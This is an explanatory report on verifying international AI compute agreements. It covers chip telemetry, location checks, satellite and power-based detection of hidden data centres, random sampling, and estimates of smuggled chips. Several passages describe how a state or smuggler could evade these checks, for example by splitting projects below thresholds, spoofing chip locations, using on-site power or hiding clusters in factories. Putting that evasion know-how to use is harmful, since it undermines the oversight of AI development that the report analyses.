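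Inspectors still needed better ways to carry out the duty the board had recognised. The Additional Protocol, which the agency introduced on 15 May 1997, gives them more information and wider access. Countries that adopt it describe their nuclear activities from uranium mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take dust samples, whose particles may reveal undeclared enrichment.

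The protocol is voluntary, as the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes. A government planning a secret programme can refuse to sign it, although refusing may attract attention. The countries that accept the closest inspection are therefore a self-selected group, like owners who volunteer for chip monitoring.

For a country with an ordinary safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, the agency concludes only that the declared material stayed in peaceful use. If a protocol is in force and inspectors find no sign of undeclared material or activities, the agency can extend that conclusion to all of the country's nuclear material. The broader conclusion doesn't prove that nothing is hidden, because it rests on a judgement about how thorough the search was.

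By December 1998, no major questions about Iraq's nuclear disarmament remained, according to a document that the Acronym Institute reproduces. But inspectors still didn't know how far Iraq had got with weapon design and centrifuges, or how much foreign help it had received. They also lacked evidence that it had given up its nuclear ambitions for good. After the American-led invasion in 2003, the Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, so in this case the gaps in the inspectors' knowledge had not hidden an active programme.

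### Where the comparisons with AI chips break

| | Measurement from outside the reports | Physical sign of a violation | Total known from production? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishing | Satellite radar, except for small vessels | A ship in a closed area | No |
| Tax | Random audits and reports by employers and banks | None, only records | No |
| Nuclear | Inspections, dust samples and satellite images | Special plants and traces of uranium | Partly, if mining and enrichment records are honest |
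| AI chips | Satellite images of large data centres | Power use and heat, which harmless work also produces | Largely, from chip makers' output and sales |

Unreported chips are easier to count than unreported fishing vessels. A few companies make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so analysts can estimate how many exist and subtract the number that report. Researchers had no comparable total for fishing vessels and needed radar to find out how many were not reporting. But subtraction doesn't show what the unreported chips are being used for.

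Locating a fishing vessel by radar can reveal more than locating a chip, because many fishing rules depend on place. A trawler in a closed area is good evidence of a violation, though it may only be passing through. A chip is harder to find because it is small and kept indoors, and finding it settles whether someone broke a rule only if the rule is about location, as an export control is.

The IRS can draw a random sample of tax filers because it has a list of them and the legal power to examine their records. A chip regulator could do the same with governed chips, but the comparison fails for smuggled chips because the regulator has no list of them. A random sample of governed chips would correct for poor targeting among those chips, but not for displacement to ungoverned ones.

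A treaty inspectorate would most fear a single large government-backed project surrounded by honest declarations, and Iraq is the closest match. But a secret enrichment plant has few innocent explanations and can leave traces of uranium, whereas a cluster doing secret training may look from outside just like one answering customers' questions. The inspectors in Iraq also had broad powers that the country accepted only after losing a war, and an AI treaty is unlikely to begin with such powers.

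The best comparison may change as coverage grows. When a chip mandate begins, most chips that don't report will probably be like the untracked fishing fleet, in that their owners never had a duty to report. If later rules also cover older chips, foreign chips and chips inside the United States, fewer chips will have a harmless reason for not reporting. The chips that still don't report would be far fewer, but they could have more in common with Iraq's undeclared programme.

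## What clean telemetry proves about compliance

Suppose every governed chip in a country reports for a year, and all the reports describe permitted work. To certify that the country complied with a treaty, an inspectorate would have to establish both that the governed chips followed the rules and that no other chips broke them. The reports are direct evidence for the first claim. They support the second only to the extent that someone planning a violation would have used a governed chip.

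The same gap exists on a small scale today. Even if every chip that Nvidia tracks with Fleet Intelligence were in the right place, auditors would still know almost nothing about the chips smuggled into China.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem more finely. Most of them work at RAND, an American research institute, and they consider rules on large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips running for several months. Under their scheme, owners declare their large clusters and what they use them for. A verifier then has three jobs:

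- Check the declared uses. The jobs must have happened as the owner described them, and the models, data and code must meet the rule.
- Look for undeclared uses of known clusters, by accounting for all the working time of the declared chips.
- Look for hidden clusters, which may have a building to themselves or occupy part of a known data centre.

Telemetry gives only partial evidence that a declared job complied with the rules. Power and memory readings might confirm that a job declared as inference was not training, but they cannot show that a model passed a required safety test. For that, Baker and colleagues suggest that chips could sign certificates recording which code, data and model produced each result. A verifier could also rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared job on chips it trusts.

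The second task is to check declared jobs against the cluster's total chip time. A cluster of 10,000 chips has 300,000 chip-days available in a 30-day month. If its declared jobs need 270,000, power readings should show chips idle for the other 30,000. If the chips were busy instead, somebody did undeclared work equal to 1,000 chips running all month. Declared jobs that seem unusually slow would be another warning sign, because the owner may be hiding other work by overstating how long those jobs take.

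These estimates have a margin of error, and a large owner can hide a lot of work inside it. If the verifier's figures could be wrong by 2%, an owner of 500,000 governed chips could conceal as much work as 10,000 chips can do. A training run would be awkward to spread so thinly across the chips, but the work of answering users' questions with a finished model would be easier to spread.

Telemetry helps least with hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues point out that even their signed certificates would not solve this problem. They suggest chips that block forbidden work wherever they are, but these would have to resist tampering by a government, and the verifier would still have to find older chips that lack the feature. Existing chips may also be too insecure for any of these measures. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

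A rule-breaker has to get past only one of the three checks and will probably choose the weakest. If the chances of detection are 99% for false declarations, 95% for undeclared use of known clusters and 30% for hidden clusters, the chance of catching a well-informed rule-breaker is about 30%. Raising the 95% to 99% would not change that. A rule-breaker could also split a project between a known cluster and a hidden one, so that each part falls below the threshold. Baker and colleagues propose guarding against this by setting the threshold for each check at half the overall rule's threshold.

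### How much a clean year should lower suspicion

To see what clean reports show about compliance, suppose an inspectorate thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret project, and has a 95% chance of catching one that runs on governed chips. Imagine 1,000 such countries, 200 of which have a project. Suppose also that investigators clear up every false alarm.

If nine in ten projects would use ungoverned hardware, the monitor never observes 180 of the 200. The inspectorate catches 19 of the other 20 and misses one. Clean reports come from 981 countries, of which 800 have no project and 181 do. A clean report should therefore lower the estimated probability that a country has a project from 20% to 181/981, or 18.5%.

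If only one in ten of the 200 projects would use ungoverned hardware, the other 180 run on governed chips, and the inspectorate catches 171 of them. The remaining 829 countries send clean reports, but 29 of them have a project, 20 on ungoverned hardware and 9 that the inspectorate missed. The probability that a country with a clean report has a project therefore falls to 3.5%.

The general formula is Bayes' rule:

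belief after clean reports = p × m / (p × m + 1 − p), where m = u + (1 − u) × (1 − d)

Here p is the starting belief, u is the share of projects that would use ungoverned hardware, and d is the chance of catching a project on governed chips. The chance that a project leaves the reports clean is m.

| Projects that would use ungoverned hardware | Belief after clean reports, 95% detector | Belief after clean reports, perfect detector |
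|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| 90% | 18.5% | 18.4% |

When most projects would avoid governed chips, perfecting the detector lowers the estimated probability of a violation by only a tenth of a percentage point. Waiting doesn't help much either. If a project stays on ungoverned hardware, telemetry from the governed chips will be clean every year, so the estimate will never fall below 18.4%.

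A better detector can make clean reports less reassuring. Suppose the old detector caught half the projects on governed chips, and only 30% of projects avoided those chips because the detector was weak. Clean reports would have lowered the belief to 14%. If the 95% detector raises the share of projects on ungoverned hardware to 90%, the same clean reports lower the belief only to 18.5%. This assumes that the new detector moved projects without stopping any. If 60 of the 200 countries also gave up their projects because of it, the belief after clean reports would be about 13%.

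Two officials could therefore agree about the starting belief, the detector and the reports but still reach 3.5% and 18.5% because they disagree about u. Nobody has measured u for AI chips, and nobody can infer it from clean reports. It probably differs between countries too, since a government with its own chipmakers has more alternatives than a start-up with one cloud account.

Searching for hidden hardware would reduce uncertainty about compliance more than improving detection on governed chips. If 180 projects use ungoverned hardware and a search finds half of them, 91 undetected projects would remain among the 891 countries with nothing found against them. The probability that any given one of these countries has a project would fall to 10.2%, much lower than a perfect detector on governed chips could bring it.

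### Three tasks, two of which have a fallback

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, follow the chips instead of the declarations. They ask how a chip could end up breaking an agreement, and find three tasks for whoever enforces it:

- Preventing escape from control, so that chips in monitored facilities do no forbidden work.
- Preventing uncontrolled acquisition, so that every new chip goes into a monitored facility.
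- Finding hidden capacity, meaning existing chips that their owners never declared.

One analysis sorted the policies in eight proposed agreements and verification schemes by task, and found that the proposals focus most on preventing escape. Workload telemetry serves that task. Location reports also help with acquisition, because a chip that goes missing on its way to a data centre fails its location check.

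Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly optimistic about the first two tasks, because each has a drastic fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a monitored facility is doing, they can cut its power. If they cannot track new chips, governments can halt production, which depends on a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Hidden capacity has no such fallback, because nobody can switch off a data centre they haven't found.

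The three tasks also depend on one another. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, when a country joins, but they have to keep searching if new chips keep ending up elsewhere.

The optimism about the first two tasks seems technically justified, but the analysis leaves out legal, commercial and political obstacles, which may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. A country would have to give foreign inspectors continuing access to its chips and accept that they might turn off its largest data centres. Current checks on acquisition are also far from reliable, as the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips shows.

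### How small a data centre can hide

A search for hidden clusters relies on the heat and power use of AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare facilities of three sizes:

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Cooling equipment | Similar-looking places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Few buildings of the same size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
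| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Very many commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out in a satellite image. A hundred H100s fit inside a 12-metre shipping container and need no unusual cooling.

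Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Data centres draw steady power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills, cryptocurrency miners and other customers also have steady loads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. They also cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, a number inspectors could plausibly work through. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate rises to 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and many ordinary businesses have similar loads.

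Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, and that detection weakens sharply below that size. The figure rests on one small study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every facility above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

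Four misses are too few to establish the smallest detectable size, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the study doesn't establish it. They also acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. The test also has a selection problem. Somebody had to know already where the data centres were to score the program, so the test presumably contained no well-hidden ones.

The limit is also defined by power rather than computing capacity. Ten megawatts corresponds to about 10,000 H100s. If a newer chip did twice as much work for the same power, a building just below the limit could hold nearly 20,000 H100-equivalents.

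Deliberate concealment makes a facility of any size harder to find. An owner could generate power on site, which keeps the facility out of the utility's records, or put the chips in a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they expect one of 100,000 to be difficult to conceal. They also say concealment needs more study, so these figures are closer to informed guesses than measurements.

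Other methods can supplement satellite images and power records. Aircraft can capture more detail, but a country can refuse to let them fly over. Ground sensors can pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, even underground, but somebody must first suspect a site and place sensors near it. Combining methods helps most when they fail for different reasons. For example, satellite images might miss a data centre inside an old factory, while power records show suspiciously high electricity use there.

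### Counting chips from the factory

Another way to detect hidden hardware is to compare the number of chips made with the number declared or destroyed. Suppose factories have made 10 million chips, owners have declared 9.6 million, and recyclers have destroyed 300,000. The remaining 100,000 chips are missing, enough for a very large cluster. This method works even if smugglers don't report their chips, because a smuggler who hides a chip from the landmark servers cannot remove it from the factory's production records.

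This method is imprecise because it finds a small number by subtracting large ones. If the records of broken and destroyed chips could be wrong by 100,000 in either direction, which is 1% of production, the true number of missing chips could be anywhere from zero to 200,000. When an agreement began, there would also already be years' worth of chips whose owners nobody had tracked. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips are unaccounted for today, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

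A hundred thousand missing chips could form one secret cluster, or they could be spread across a thousand university laboratories and warehouses. Counting the missing chips shows how large a hidden project could be, but inspectors still have to find out whether one exists.

### What random inspections can find

Suppose a share q of the sites on an inspectorate's list contain a violation, and inspectors recognise it when they see it. A visit to a randomly chosen site finds nothing with probability 1 − q. If k visits are independent, they all find nothing with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

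1 − (1 − q)^k

If 20 of 1,000 listed data centres contain a violation, q is 0.02. Fifty visits have a 64% chance of finding at least one, and 149 visits have a 95% chance. Random inspection works well when many sites break the rule.

Random inspection works badly against a single secret project. If one site in 1,000 contains a violation and inspectors never visit the same site twice, 50 visits have a 5% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance takes 950 visits. If the project is somewhere that isn't on the list, such as a disused factory, inspectors won't find it even if they visit all 1,000 listed sites.

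The formula also assumes that violations stay where they are, so owners must not know when inspectors are coming, as Rehman argued.

Baker and colleagues suggest sampling chips instead of sites. An inspector would pick serial numbers at random from the factories' records and ask the registered owners to show those chips. Every chip would be subject to these checks from manufacture to destruction. The sample could include chips in a hidden cluster, because the factories' records list them even though no record lists the building.

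If 100,000 of 10 million chips are in a hidden cluster, q is 1%, and a random sample of 300 serial numbers has a 95% chance of including at least one chip that its owner cannot produce. For the same chance, the sample would need about 3,000 serial numbers if the hidden cluster had 10,000 chips, and about 30,000 if it had 1,000. Like satellites, this method is best at finding the largest clusters.

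A missing chip would start an investigation but would not settle it, because chips can also disappear for dull reasons, such as bad record-keeping after a bankruptcy. If 0.5% of all chips had disappeared for such reasons, a sample of 300 would include an average of 1.5 of them. Sampling would also miss a cluster built entirely from chips made in a country that had refused to join the agreement, because those chips would not be on the list.

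The same arithmetic applies to whistleblowers, who can reveal a hidden site even if it is on no list, satellites have missed it and none of its chips report. Suppose each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is about 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. But people do not decide independently, and a government would choose its staff for their loyalty or threaten their families. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, though they consider them relatively simple and ready to use. Baker and colleagues would also have inspectors interview staff, whose accounts might contradict one another, and they expect governments to keep using their own spies.

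### What partial telemetry is still good for

The best case for partial telemetry is that it can reveal violations, even if its clean reports are only weak evidence of compliance. In the earlier example, clean reports lower the estimated probability of a violation from 20% to 18.5%, but catching a secret training run would raise it to nearly 100%.

Export controls are also hard to enforce without telemetry. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*) that the Commerce Department has no reliable way of knowing where chips end up after export. CNAS (2025) argues that location features would show which devices smugglers had taken and which exporters had sold them. An investigator could then trace one failed check to a reseller with many other customers.

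*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the most careful assessment of this argument. It concludes that location verification would help enforcement by generating leads and imposing costs on smugglers, at a "feasible but non-trivial" cost. But it warns of "significant shortcomings" that limit the method's value, and argues that they have received too little attention.

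A clean location check cannot rule out a hidden customer, such as ByteDance in Malaysia. Voltgrid News also relays a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip in a prohibited location appear to be in a permitted location.

CSET recommends timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up the leads. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise, who co-wrote the CSET report, says that inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. The result is striking, but it depends on the assumptions behind the simulations, however many were run. It also applies only to chips whose intended location is on file, since timed signals can't find a cluster that nobody has listed.

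CSET would also make one organisation responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and have a certified third party run the landmark servers to avoid conflicts of interest. This would make clean reports more trustworthy than under Nvidia's current arrangement, in which the company that sold the chips also runs the checks.

The burdens that telemetry places on smugglers are harder to value. Feldgoise told Tavenner that how much smuggling they would deter is "unknowable". But they can matter even if they deter nobody, because a project that has to buy through smugglers, run its own generators and keep its staff quiet involves more people and leaves more traces than one that rents chips from an ordinary cloud company.

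Telemetry can also free inspectors to visit sites that do not report. Suppose a country has 1,000 known data centres, one of which contains a secret project, and the inspectorate can make 100 visits a year. Without telemetry, random visits have a 10% chance of finding the project. Now suppose 900 of the data centres have governed chips with reliable workload reports, and the project is in one of the other 100. The inspectorate can keep 20 visits for following up alarms and use 80 on the sites that do not report, which raises the chance to 80%.

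The improvement comes from the visits, so it lasts only as long as the inspectorate keeps making them. A finance ministry that saw a year of clean reports might well ask why the country needs so many inspectors. If it cut their visits to the non-reporting sites from 80 to 10, the chance of finding the project would fall back to 10%, the same as before anyone installed the telemetry.

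## Estimating worldwide AI activity from partial data

Governments and researchers also want figures for the whole world, whether or not anyone has broken a rule. "AI activity" can mean how much computing capacity exists, how much of it people use and for what, or what share of that use is risky. Sales records give fairly good estimates of capacity because they include chips that never report. Estimates of use depend partly on what users disclose, and estimates of risky use depend on it most.

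If researchers miss 3% of the world's capacity, and 80% of undeclared training runs on that 3%, they will underestimate total capacity by only 3% but undeclared training by 80%.

### What sales records can establish

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up the chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, which together account for most of the world's AI computing capacity. The estimates draw on company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, and most of their 90% intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which has disclosed shipments of its main chips, and least confident about Amazon, which analysts cover less. It checks its sales figures by comparing the components those sales would require with industry estimates of component supply, according to its *AI chip components documentation*.

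Companies had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI roughly estimates that about 16 million of these were in service if chips take three months to go from delivery to operation, and about 12 million if they take six. The difference of 4 million is much more than any plausible secret project would use.

Bookkeeping errors can be large too. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category in its ownership data, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%. An error of that size hardly matters for a world total, but it was larger than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the computing capacity smuggled into China.

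### Tracing chips to their owners

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips. In the version that Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026, it had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten call these chips, but the total appears to be in H100-equivalents. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

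Chips can be counted as "traced" without anyone having seen them. For the largest buyers, Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's statements that they provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Epoch AI raised Meta's share from about 11% to about 13% because, at 11%, the portion of Meta's spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen in 2025, during a building boom.

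This works well for big public companies. According to Epoch AI, five of them, all American, owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. Most of the remaining owners are probably ordinary businesses that analysts don't track, including dozens of smaller cloud companies. A smuggler's front company would fall into the same category, so smuggled chips already count towards the world total, but under the wrong owner.

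Drawing on customs records, Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. In the July ownership figures, China's share was under 6%. The difference doesn't measure smuggling, because the two datasets cover different periods, and one counts chips by location and the other by owner.

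### Who is missing from the data-centre database

Epoch AI locates chips by searching news reports, company statements, building permits and satellite images for individual data centres. On 3 December 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. It can calculate this share only because sales records provide a total to divide by, as a list of data centres alone would not show how many were missing.

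Most of the gaps have dull explanations:

- Epoch AI mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, because it wants to study buildings designed for AI.
- It gives priority to large sites. Those below 100 megawatts get less press coverage, though together they could hold a lot of capacity.
- Many local governments, especially outside the United States, do not put permits online.
- Some buildings have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard design is one, and it can hold tens of thousands of chips.

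Secrecy matters more in China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound because coverage is limited and information about Chinese computing is hard to get.

The capacity recorded in the database can also grow faster than world capacity. The database covered about 26% of world capacity on 31 March 2026, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis. At recent growth rates, world capacity would have slightly less than doubled by December. Because coverage rose to 46% over the same period, the capacity in the database would have more than tripled. Some of that increase would reflect Epoch AI's research rather than new construction, so treating the database as a history of AI construction would overstate how fast capacity grew.

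### How much is in use, and for what

Chip ownership is a poor indicator of use, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025. The median estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, a little under a third of all the capacity sold by then.

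These estimates depend on what the developers disclose. OpenAI is the only one of the five that has published several years of capacity figures, which it gives as electrical power, and its interval runs from about 1.3 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products, so the interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Both intervals are too wide to reveal a project using 100,000 H100-equivalents.

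The purpose of the computing is even less clear. Reported figures suggest that in 2025 OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between serving users and R&D, which includes training. But these categories are too broad to show whether any particular training run took place.

### Estimating what smugglers hide

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of smuggling is a rare attempt to measure computing capacity that people are trying to conceal. Its median estimate is that smugglers took 660,000 H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's capacity but roughly a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

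Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, one based on diversion, when chips leave lawful trade, and the other on resale, when they reach a buyer in China. The two totals should roughly agree because a smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

Epoch AI's diversion estimate starts with indictments and press reports, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up almost 90% of that. Epoch AI reduces the figure because some allegations may be false or overstated, then scales it up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

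A rough version of the calculation shows which step matters most. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the alleged Supermicro hardware was diverted, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. The midpoints of those ranges bring the total down to about 191,000. A further 20% reduction for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000. The last step is to divide by the detection rate, the share of all diversion that has come to light:

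| Assumed detection rate | Implied amount smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's own model repeatedly draws random values for all the uncertain inputs and produces a median estimate of 530,000, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Its report gives the detection rate as 10% to 80% in the main text, with a median of 25%, but as 10% to 60% in a note, with a median of 24.5%. The medians nearly match, so the discrepancy mainly affects the low end of the estimate.

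The 25% comes partly from research on other offences. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is more like fraud than like drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. This is a sensible reason to assume a higher detection rate than for drugs. But nobody has randomly audited buyers of AI chips, as a tax agency can do with taxpayers to test its assumptions. Epoch AI acknowledges that it can't confidently choose between 10% and 80% based on the evidence.

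Using one discovery rate for every case may also be wrong. Suppose investigators discover half of the volume in huge schemes like the two above, but only a tenth in small ones. The 153,000 would then scale up to about 500,000 instead of 612,000. Almost half of the 500,000 would be chips from small deals that nobody has found, and those chips would be harder to gather into one large cluster.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers. Most sell between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, a range Epoch AI takes from CNAS. If 75 sellers averaged 2,000 chips each, they would sell 150,000. Epoch AI also estimates that only about 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers whom reporters could find, which would raise the total to about 183,000. Its full model, which also covers 2025, has a median of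 700,000 H100-equivalents and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The combined interval is narrower than either original, which is justified only if the two methods go wrong for different reasons. They use different arithmetic, but both rely heavily on what journalists uncovered, and some cases appear in both.

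Two other estimates provide less independent support than they appear to. CNAS estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips to China in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. The ChinaTalk figure builds on the CNAS one, and Epoch AI's resale model also borrows from CNAS, so an error in the CNAS assumptions about sellers could affect all three.

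C4ADS reports only what it found, so it doesn't have to guess a detection rate. It warns that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume, because they cover only six months of government records and only chips that the documents mention by name. Epoch AI's figure is less certain than such a count but more useful for judging the rough size of the problem. Smugglers have probably taken hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to China, and a figure above a million is quite possible.

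### Reweighting by known traits

A more common correction is reweighting, which gives extra weight to groups that are underrepresented in the data. Microsoft does something similar to estimate how many people use AI, starting with data from Windows computers whose owners allow them to send diagnostic information. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company extrapolates from those computers to whole populations.

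The estimate starts with the share of a country's active Windows users who visit AI services such as ChatGPT. Multiplying that share by a factor for how common computers are in the country gives the share of working-age people who use AI on a computer. Web traffic figures are then used to add people who use AI on phones. For example, if 30% of Windows users visit AI services and the computer factor is 0.5, an estimated 15% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phone use is 1.2 times as common, another 18% use AI on a phone.

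Some people use AI on both a computer and a phone. Misra and colleagues assume that the two habits are statistically independent, so the overlap is 15% of 18%, or 2.7%, and the total is 30.3%. They acknowledge that the real overlap is probably larger. If everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone, the total would be 18%. If nobody used both, it would be 33%. The overlap cannot be measured from this telemetry, so the total could be anywhere in that range.

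Another adjustment blends a country's figure with the global one if its users share data at a lower rate than the world average. Suppose 60% of users worldwide share data but only 15% in one country do, a quarter of the average rate. The country's own figure then gets a weight of one quarter. If that figure is 40% and the global one is 20%, the blended estimate is 25%. This prevents extreme estimates from small samples, but it also pulls unusual countries towards the global average even when they really do differ from it.

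Some places have too little data to adjust. Microsoft's telemetry is sparse in Russia and Iran, and to some extent in China. Misra and colleagues combine eight countries, including Ethiopia, Sudan and Tanzania, into a single East African region. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values.

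Estimates from partial data are still useful for a common and mostly innocent activity such as using ChatGPT, because few people turn off Windows diagnostics to hide it. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of the year, and RYT9 (2026), a Thai news site, gives Microsoft's second-quarter figure as 18.8%.

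A chip regulator could reweight telemetry by chip model, country and type of owner to correct for chips that don't report. But if no Huawei chips report, reweighting cannot account for them, and the regulator would have to estimate their activity from other chips, as Microsoft does with neighbouring countries. Reweighting also cannot correct for owners who have both reporting and non-reporting chips and run their secret work on the non-reporting ones.

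### Estimating a total from two lists

Analysts can estimate the number of AI clusters from two incomplete lists, using the method ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. The ecologists catch some fish, mark them and release them, then make a second catch and count how many of the fish in it are marked.

Suppose a register of governed chips lists 400 clusters, a search of satellite images and electricity records finds 300, and 120 clusters appear in both. The search found 120 of the 400 registered clusters, or 30%. If it also found 30% of all clusters, there must be 300/0.3 = 1,000. In general,

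estimated total = (size of first list × size of second list) / number on both

The two lists together contain 580 different clusters, so the method implies that another 420 are on neither. This estimate depends on the strong assumption that being on one list does not make a cluster any more or less likely to be on the other.

Owners who hide their clusters from one list usually hide them from both. Suppose that besides the 1,000 ordinary clusters there are 200 whose owners avoid registration and disguise their buildings, so each of these clusters has only a 5% chance of appearing on each list. Each list gains about 10 clusters, and the overlap grows by 0.5 on average. The estimate becomes 410 × 310 / 120.5, or about 1,055, while the true number is 1,200, so the estimate includes only about 55 of the 200 hidden clusters. If their owners avoided both lists completely, the estimate would stay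 at 1,000 no matter how many hidden clusters there were.

The estimate can also be too high. If shell companies hide 20 of the 120 matches, the overlap appears to be 100 and the estimate rises to 1,200. The estimate would also rise if the satellite team skipped sites it knew were on the register. A third list, such as customs records, can show whether two lists depend on each other, but it doesn't help with clusters whose owners keep them off all three.

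Epoch AI's diversion and resale cases somewhat resemble two overlapping lists, but Epoch AI does not use them that way and probably could not. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Supermicro servers were popular on China's black market. Nobody knows how many of those were the servers in the later indictment, so the overlap can't be counted.

### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a method for samples whose members select themselves. Economists see wages only for people who have jobs, for example, and those who would earn the least may decide not to work. Heckman modelled both the decision to work and the wage, and used the model of the decision to correct the model of the wage. For chips, the method would model whether an owner reports and use that to correct estimates of what the chips do.

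The method works best with something that changes whether owners report without changing how they use their chips. Suppose a regulator holds a lottery among owners and gives the winners free help installing reporting software. Among the losers, 60% report, and the chips of those who report spend an average of 10% of their time on large training runs. Among the winners, 90% report, and the average for those who report is 12%.

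Because the lottery was random, the two groups should be alike. The higher average must therefore come from the extra 30% of owners who report only when they get help, and their own average must be 16% to account for it. Owners who are less willing to report do more training, so the remaining 10%, who refuse even with help, may do more still.

Heckman's model estimates their share by assuming that the unmeasured influences on reporting and on training follow bell curves. It can be written as

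average among reporting owners = true average + δ × λ

Here λ depends on the share of owners who report and shrinks to zero as that share approaches 100%. It is 0.644 when 60% report and 0.195 when 90% do. δ, the strength and direction of the selection effect, is the same in both groups. Solving the two groups' equations together gives a δ of about −4.5 and a true average of 12.9%. The owners who never report would then spend about 21% of their chips' time on training.

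That last step relies heavily on the bell curve. From the data alone, the tenth that doesn't report could be doing no training or only training, so the true average could be anywhere from 10.8% to 20.8%. Unless a lottery or something similar influences reporting, the model depends almost entirely on the shape of the curve.

Chips also present a special difficulty because reporting may change how owners use them. Suppose some lottery winners, knowing that their chips will report, move training to ungoverned hardware, and the average among reporting winners falls from 12% to 10%. Both groups now average 10%, so the model would show no selection effect even though some owners were evading the monitor.

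Variation that owners cannot anticipate would be a better source. Inspectors could have every chip store sealed records and later choose at random which to collect, or they could compare areas where a network fault interrupted reporting with areas where it did not. Neither method would reveal anything about smuggled chips, which are not among the chips being monitored.

### How a mandate on new chips raises coverage

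All these corrections matter less as more chips report. A mandate that applies only to new chips can raise coverage quickly, because the stock of chips is growing fast. If capacity doubles every ten months and nobody retires any chips, it grows eightfold in thirty months, and the chips that predate the mandate then make up only one eighth of the total.

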